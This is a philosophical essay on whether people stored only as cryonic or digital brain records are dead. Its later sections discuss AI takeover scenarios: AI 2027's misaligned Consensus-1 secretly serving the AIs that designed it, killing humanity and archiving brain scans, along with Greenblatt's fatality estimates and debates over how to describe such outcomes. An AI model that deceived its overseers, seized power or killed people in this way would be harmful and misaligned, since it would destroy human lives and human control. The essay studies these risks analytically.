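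Epicurus also argued that death can't harm us because we no longer exist when it comes. This argument is harder to apply to Alex because, if the information view is right, she still exists and can be deprived of something. If she has ceased to exist, Nagel would say that the victim is the woman she was, whose possibilities were never fulfilled.

But not every unrealised possibility is a misfortune. Nagel admits he doesn't know how likely a possibility has to be before its loss counts as one. If nobody in 2100 knows how to revive Alex, it would be odd to say she suffers a new misfortune every year that they fail to. But once there is a working machine in the next room that can revive her, her keeper is withholding something definite from her.

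### Frozen bodies and frozen embryos

The best-known storage failure happened in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, where the Cryonics Society of California kept bodies in a cemetery vault. Song and Dever explain that the society relied on relatives to pay for refrigeration. Grieving families usually paid for a year or two and then stopped. The society ran out of money, and the bodies thawed. The exception was James Bedford, a psychology professor whom the society had frozen in 1967. He was the first person preserved this way and is still in storage.

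The freezing was crude and may have destroyed the information in these people's brains long before they thawed. But if it hadn't, then on Merkle's view whoever stopped paying had let them die. If a person who is never revived was dead all along, the thaw made no difference to them, which seems wrong if they still had a chance of revival until then. Someone who holds the organism view can also say that they were already dead, but because of the state of their bodies, not because the money later ran out.

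Later organisations such as Alcor ask for the money in advance and pay for refrigeration out of the interest, much as cemeteries fund the upkeep of graves. This lowers h but does not raise r. An endowment that covers only refrigeration could keep someone in storage indefinitely without paying for any attempt to revive them.

Fertility clinics provide a real version of the two identical records. A couple might freeze two embryos on the same day, have a child from one, and leave the other in storage indefinitely. Hardly anyone would say the unused embryo had been dead since the day it was frozen. It is still viable in Luper's sense, whether or not the couple ever want another child. This supports the view that status depends on present condition.

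The comparison is limited because an embryo needs only warming and a womb, while Alex needs repairs to most of her brain. An embryo has no memories or personality to lose, so Merkle's criterion doesn't apply to it, and it never hoped to wake up. Nagel doubts that never being born can be a misfortune for anyone, unless things can be good or bad for an embryo. Leaving an embryo in storage forever may therefore harm nobody, even though leaving Alex there would deprive her of the rest of her life.

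### What a keeper owes

Some of a keeper's duties don't depend on whether Alex is dead. If the keeper promised to try to revive her, or took her money on that understanding, the promise still holds if she is dead. Nagel thinks breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead person. So someone who believes Alex died on the couch can still believe her keeper would wrong her by leaving her in the jar.

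Whether she has interests of her own, apart from any promise, is more controversial. In the University at Buffalo discussion, Kershnar claimed that a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness has no interests. Hershenov replied that this isn't true of someone who could wake but never will. He thinks a person's interests last until the brain structures that underlie them are destroyed, so a sleeping man would keep his interests even if doctors drugged him to stay asleep for the rest of his life. Hershenov was discussing living patients, but if the same reasoning applies to a fixed brain, Alex may still have an interest in waking up, while someone whose brain has been cremated does not.

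Even so, a keeper can't owe unlimited effort. Revival might cost more than a hospital spends on a thousand living patients, or the keeper might be a great-grandchild who inherited the jar and never promised anything. It seems reasonable to ask less of that person than of a company that sold Alex her place. But any keeper, whether a relative, a company or an AI system, can usually hand the record over fairly easily to someone willing to attempt revival. A keeper who won't revive her and won't let anyone else try is much harder to defend than one who can't afford to.

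A keeper may also have good reasons to wait. Suppose an attempt today has a 50% chance of success and would destroy the brain if it failed, but in twenty years the chance will be 90%. With a 0.5% yearly risk of loss, Alex has about a 90% chance of lasting that long, so waiting raises her overall chance to about 81%. If she doesn't mind when she wakes up, the keeper should wait as long as each year's improvement outweighs the risk of losing her. Once another year would raise the chance only from 90% to 90.2%, the keeper should go ahead.

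The safer the storage, the longer a keeper who follows this reasoning would wait. If there were no risk of loss, even a tiny improvement in the chance of success would justify another year's delay, and a conscientious keeper might wait forever. Alex could prevent this by leaving instructions about what chance would be good enough for her.

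## How to describe an AI takeover that leaves people only as records

A keeper is usually a relative or a company that the stored person chose. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), the keeper is an AI that has just killed everyone whose records it holds. The scenario follows a few years of AI development in detail and has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival despite fears that its own AI is misaligned. By 2029 the two countries' AIs have agreed on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is officially meant to help both countries flourish but really serves the AIs that designed it.

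In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It kills most of them within hours with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

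By 2035, rings of satellites orbit the sun, and the brain scans are kept in a memory bank with the genomes of humans, other animals and plants. These records are all that is left from an earlier era. Nobody in the story has run any of the stored scans. The story doesn't rule out a later revival, but it ends with the remark that Earth-born civilization has a glorious future, "but not with us".

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, dismisses *AI 2027* as mostly science-fiction speculation and points out that each added detail can make a story more believable while making it less probable. That is a fair reason to doubt this exact ending, but any takeover in which AIs kept usable scans would raise the question of whether the victims are dead.

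The footnote makes sense only if the scans hold the information that matters. The robots start work after the victims have died, but synapses stay identifiable for at least four hours after the heart stops, and often for most of a day. To collect 90% of eight billion bodies within four hours, 100 million robots would each have to collect 18 an hour, or three an hour if they had a whole day. So the number of people who "actually died", in the footnote's sense, depends partly on how quickly the robots work.

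### Which uploads count as deaths

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Ryan Greenblatt published at Redwood Research in September 2025, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. In that case, he expected about half of the people now alive to die and put the chance of human extinction at around 25%. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

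The figure of one half is an average. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that everyone dies, and thought that in the remaining 75% of cases about 35% of people would die on average. This gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%. The average is a poor guide to what a typical takeover would be like. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about which outcomes are likely, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

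Both of Greenblatt's estimates depend on definitions in his footnotes. He counts some people as dead whom a doctor would call alive, such as those whose brains an AI has rewired without their informed consent, making them extremely different. He counts uploading ("digitizing and emulating someone's brain") as death only if the person didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years.

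Suppose that robots scan Alex's brain without asking her, destroy it, and run the scan in a simulated town. Under this definition, she hasn't died if she would accept this after thinking it over, but she has if she would be horrified, perhaps because she can't stand life in the town. The same procedure might therefore count as death for Alex but not for her neighbour. This is an odd way to define death as a physical event, but it makes more sense for estimating how many people would suffer something as bad as death.

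These definitions were written for people who are emulated, whereas the robots in *AI 2027* digitize brains without emulating them. One could describe the victims' uploads as unfinished, in which case nobody can yet tell whether they died. Or one could say that no upload has taken place, so the AI has killed them in the ordinary sense. What the victims would accept on reflection supports the second reading. Endless storage would deprive Alex of as much of her future as cremation would, so she would presumably object to it.

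A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a related case, in which an AI keeps uploads paused until it has a reason to run them, such as meeting aliens who value human minds. Since such a reason is very unlikely to arise, the commenter thought these people would effectively be dead. Someone who appears to be Greenblatt replied, agreeing that "paused uploads which never get unpaused count as death" but adding that running some uploads would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them probably would.

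If this rule also covers scans that have never run, everyone in the memory bank is dead unless the AI eventually runs their scan. Their status would then depend on the future, so nobody in 2031 could say how many people had died in 2030. Waiting out Greenblatt's 300 years wouldn't settle the number either, because the AI might run the first scan in year 301.

### How the definitions affect the estimates

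Another commenter pressed Greenblatt on uploading without consent. The commenter thought an AI that cared only slightly about people would probably store or upload them rather than go to the trouble of keeping them physically alive. Most people, given their present beliefs, would regard being stored or uploaded as closer to death than to survival.

Greenblatt found the classification messy when a person would later be fine with having been uploaded. But he didn't think counting every upload without informed consent as a death would change his numbers much. Keeping people physically alive would take an AI only slightly more resources than uploading them, so an AI that cared about their wishes at all would probably leave them in their bodies.

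In a later exchange he was less optimistic. He had originally estimated a 25% chance that the AIs' industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people, and he now estimated about a 35% chance that it would kill more than half. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. It is unclear from his wording whether he meant extinction from industrial expansion, which he had earlier put at 15%, or from any cause, in which case his estimate hadn't changed. He wrote that the details of what counts as extinction might matter a great deal, and that much of the change in his views came from his uncertainty about them.

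Greenblatt then suggested that a "crux" for the commenter was whether non-consensual uploads count as deaths if the person would probably accept them later. The commenter replied that either answer would be fine, and that the more important doubt was whether aliens who wanted to preserve humans would want for them what humans want for themselves. So they disagreed mainly about what AIs would do, although the definition of death had some effect on the numbers.

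The size of that effect depends on how often takeovers leave people only as records. Suppose that in one takeover in ten, the AI kills everyone, scans 90% of them, and never runs a scan. If the stored people are dead, these takeovers add 10 percentage points to both the expected share of people who die and the probability of extinction. If the stored people aren't dead, they add 1 point to the expected share who die and nothing to the probability of extinction, provided that extinction requires every human to be dead. Someone who started with Greenblatt's original estimates of 50% and 25%, and included these deaths in them, could lower them to 41% and 15% by deciding that the stored people aren't dead, without changing any prediction about what the AIs would do.

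Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements over such figures should change what people do about AI, because a takeover would leave humans without power even if it killed none of them. The definitions matter more when someone uses the figures to tell the public what to expect.

### Whether to say that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that the title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend with an unprecedented cure and leave them paralysed from the neck down, but no one would mention that possibility in the warning.

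This is a good reason to leave out unlikely outcomes, but it doesn't show what to call the outcome in which scans survive, because the paralysed friend is plainly alive and the status of the people in the memory bank is in dispute.

Nate Soares had addressed that outcome more directly two years earlier, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argued that an AI with no interest in people would kill them because it could use their energy and atoms for something else. In the comments he accepted that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he saw no need to qualify the statement that humanity will die. As far as he could tell, every plausible continuation of humanity would involve something he counted "pretty squarely" as death, such as a fire that consumed everyone's bodies and sent them to whatever afterlives there are. He pointed out that most people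 say they believe in an afterlife, yet warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

Soares took much the same position when he replied to Greenblatt in 2025. He expected that most ways of selling copies of people to aliens would include a step most people would call death. He thought the possibility of such sales too exotic to mention when explaining the basic danger, but was happy to acknowledge it if someone raised it.

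The comparison with an afterlife shows that people ordinarily use "die" for the destruction of the body, whatever they think happens next. It is less convincing as a reason not to mention the scans. Most people already have an opinion about the afterlife, but few who hear that AI will kill everyone would guess that the speaker thinks it might also keep copies of their brains.

The opposing argument in the same discussion is that listeners deserve an accurate answer about whether AI will kill them. One commenter argued that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the distant universe. Telling people that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, if that isn't true, could mislead them into worrying more about AI than they otherwise would. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the latest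 emissions target would soon kill every human. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also wanted Soares to use numbers in his argument. He thought a takeover had something like a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, not 99%.

These objections are mainly about people who might go on living in their own bodies. About these people, the two sides disagree more over what would happen than over how to describe it. Soares accepted that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

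There is less agreement about records. Another commenter on Soares's post gave probabilities that AI would kill various fractions of humanity, and did not count it as killing if the AI "cryonically preserves everyone's brains and then revives people later". This exception requires revival, so it doesn't cover the memory bank in *AI 2027*. If no one ever runs the scans, Soares would say that everyone had died, and it seems Greenblatt would too. Saying that everyone had died also fits ordinary usage, although a supporter of the information view would disagree.

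The case for mentioning the scans is stronger if someone might run them. Mentioning them needn't make the warning less alarming. One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that many religious people would prefer a painless death to being uploaded, traded to aliens and kept in a zoo. Telling these people only that everyone would die would frighten them less than describing the real danger.

### Counting eight billion people

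To see how much the verdict depends on the view, suppose an AI scans 90% of the world's eight billion people, or 7.2 billion, capturing everything relevant about their memories and personalities. It then kills all eight billion and destroys their bodies. It never runs any of the scans, and the other 800 million people leave no usable record.

The view that stored people are neither alive nor dead needs two rows, because its supporters disagree about whether it covers people who exist only as digital data. *The Third State* includes them, but Gilmore's version does not, because it requires an organism that is still capable of living.

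| | Dead | Suspended | Living |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not dead while the information survives** | 0.8 billion | 7.2 billion | 0 |
| **Stored people are dead** | 8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| **Neither alive nor dead (Gilmore)** | 8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| **Neither alive nor dead (*The Third State*)** | 0.8 billion | 7.2 billion | 0 |

The last column is the same in every row. None of the views implies that anyone is living, so they disagree only about whether 7.2 billion people are dead or suspended. Even on the most favourable count, the AI has killed 800 million people, roughly ten times as many as died in the Second World War. The remark that "only a few people actually died" could be true only if the robots had scanned nearly everyone.

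The 7.2 billion in the first row also depends on a generous reading of Merkle's criterion, in which a scan counts. If only a person's physical remains count, all eight billion are dead on this view too. The quality of the scans matters as well. If half of them had missed something essential, the first row would show 4.4 billion dead and 3.6 billion suspended, even though the AI would still have 7.2 billion files.

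The count would be different if the AI had kept bodies. Suppose it had put the 7.2 billion people into a human version of cryptobiosis, and they needed only warming to revive. Gilmore would count them as suspended and Luper as living. Many people who would call the scanned victims dead would hesitate to say the same of these people. The organism view could also imply that they hadn't died, provided it defines death as the loss of a capacity.

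Now suppose the AI stores the scans until 2100 and then deletes them to free up space. On the information view, 7.2 billion people die that day. If stored people are dead, nobody dies in 2100, because everyone was already dead in 2030. The total is eight billion deaths on both views, so a history of the takeover that gave only the total would leave out that the views differ by seventy years on when most of the deaths occurred.

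Finally, suppose that instead of deleting the scans, the AI runs one of them, Alex's, and that she is fine with this on reflection. If running a scan continues a person's life, one human is now alive, so extinction has not occurred by Greenblatt's definition, though the number of deaths has hardly changed. If an emulation is only a copy, all eight billion people are still dead and there is a new person who remembers being Alex.

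### Whether the species is extinct

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Under this definition, the species is extinct in the worked example, whichever of the three views about the people is right. Greenblatt's definition requires every human to be dead, so the species is not extinct on the information view.

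The two definitions normally agree because every member of a species is either living or dead. Storage might leave billions of people neither living nor dead. Someone who accepts both the information view and Sienicki and Sienicki's definition would then have to say that humanity is extinct although most humans haven't died. These claims are compatible because "extinct" describes a species and "dead" describes an individual, so the two words can have different criteria.

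Ordinary usage favours calling the species extinct. Biologists have sequenced the genomes of woolly mammoths, and people still say mammoths are extinct. People might hesitate to call a plant extinct if it survived only as seeds in a freezer, because the seeds could grow. They wouldn't hesitate if it survived only as a genome on a disk. The scans in the memory bank are more like the genome than the seeds.

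The memory bank in *AI 2027* contains both genomes and brain scans. An AI could in principle use the genomes to grow new human babies, which would restore *Homo sapiens* without bringing back any of the people it had killed. It could use the scans to run emulations of those people, who would remember their lives but wouldn't be organisms, so the species would still be extinct.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leaves open whether humanity counts as extinct if no biological humans remain but human emulations keep running. The report focuses on extinction partly because people might agree more easily on what counts as extinction than on what counts as a benefit. That is probably true of most disasters, but running emulations are an exception. If nobody runs the scans, humanity is more clearly extinct, because no human organisms or minds are active.

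In Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending, the AI has also bioengineered human-like creatures that sit in office-like environments all day, approving of everything they see. They are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". Many biologists classify dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf, so if the comparison were exact, the creatures might be members of *Homo sapiens*. The species would then have survived, but hardly anyone would regard that as a success. Greenblatt avoids this result by excluding human-like beings that aren't really downstream of people now living.

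How bad the outcome is also depends less than it seems on whether the word "extinct" applies. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people disappear, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad as well, because of everything that will then never happen. Derek Parfit, for example, thought that the difference between killing 99% and 100% of humanity was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone takes away the whole future.

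If nobody ever runs the records, they make little difference on either kind of view. The people in them lose the rest of their lives, as they would by dying, and an equivalence theorist should care about that loss even if "death" isn't the right word for it. They also have no children and finish no projects, so the further losses are complete too. If someone eventually runs the records, they could make an enormous difference. "Extinct" therefore accurately describes the species in the worked example, but people usually take extinction to be final, so it is a poor word for an outcome in which the people recorded might still come back.

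### Describing the outcome without the disputed words

A description of the worked example doesn't need the words "dead" or "extinct". No living human body remains. Scans detailed enough to run exist for 7.2 billion of the eight billion people, but none is running, and the AIs that hold all the power will never run one. People who disagree about the status of the 7.2 billion can all accept this description, and each part rules out an outcome that the others would allow.

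The table compares the example with several others. It assumes that a running emulation has a mind.

| | Living bodies | Running minds | Intact records | Prospect of revival | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing kept** | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | AIs |
| **Scans never run (the example)** | 0 | 0 | 7.2 billion | None | AIs |
| **Scans that an AI might run** | 0 | 0 | 7.2 billion | Some | AIs |
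| **Scans running** | 0 | 7.2 billion | 7.2 billion | Already happened | AIs |
| **People kept in shelters** | 8 billion | 8 billion | 0 | Not needed | AIs |
| **Voluntary uploading** | 0 | 8 billion | 8 billion | Already happened | Emulated people |

A description that doesn't say whether people still have living bodies makes life as an emulation sound much like life in a shelter, since in both, billions of people think and talk under the control of AIs. Someone who believes an emulation is only a copy would regard the shelter as survival and the emulation as death followed by the creation of a stranger. People in the shelter could also have children in the ordinary way, so the species would continue. Greenblatt discusses both shelters and uploads as ways an AI with a small amount of concern for humans might keep them alive, and estimates that keeping them only as uploads might take a thousandth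 of the resources needed to preserve the Earth.

If a description of a takeover doesn't say whether any minds are running, readers can't tell whether anyone is having experiences. "The AI has everyone's brain scans" could describe an archive of inactive scans or a simulated world full of people. Stored people probably can't suffer, but running emulations might, and an AI that kept scans for study could run them in ways that the people scanned would hate. Greenblatt notes that some outcomes for people now living could be worse than death.

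The number of intact records matters even to someone who thinks that stored people are dead. A later owner of the memory bank could run any usable scans the AI had kept, and a technician who wiped the disks would remove that possibility. If the AI had kept nothing, nobody could bring those people back. In ordinary usage, the statement that AI killed eight billion people is true in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Whether a record is intact matters too, because a scan of a brain that had decayed for a week might be a very large file that preserves too little of the person.

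The prospect of revival is the easiest part to forget because the records don't show it. Two memory banks could hold identical files even if one belongs to an AI that will never open them and the other to an AI with a 1% chance of running them all. That is a difference of 72 million expected revivals, about the population of Thailand. The phrase "for future study or revival" leaves this prospect unclear, since an AI could keep every scan for study and never intend to revive anyone.

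A description also needs to include who holds power. In the table, a world of emulations under AI control looks much like one in which everyone chose to upload, apart from the 800 million missing people and the last column. But in the voluntary case, the emulated people can decide whether to pause, copy or delete anyone. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes outcomes in which digital post-humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable fraction of the power. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent human disempowerment as a catastrophe distinct from extinction, because people could lose all influence over the future while remaining alive and prosperous. The people in the shelters are disempowered in this sense, since they are all alive but need the AIs' permission to leave. If the AIs later ran all the stored scans, the 7.2 billion people would wake up in the same position, and the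 AIs could switch them off again.
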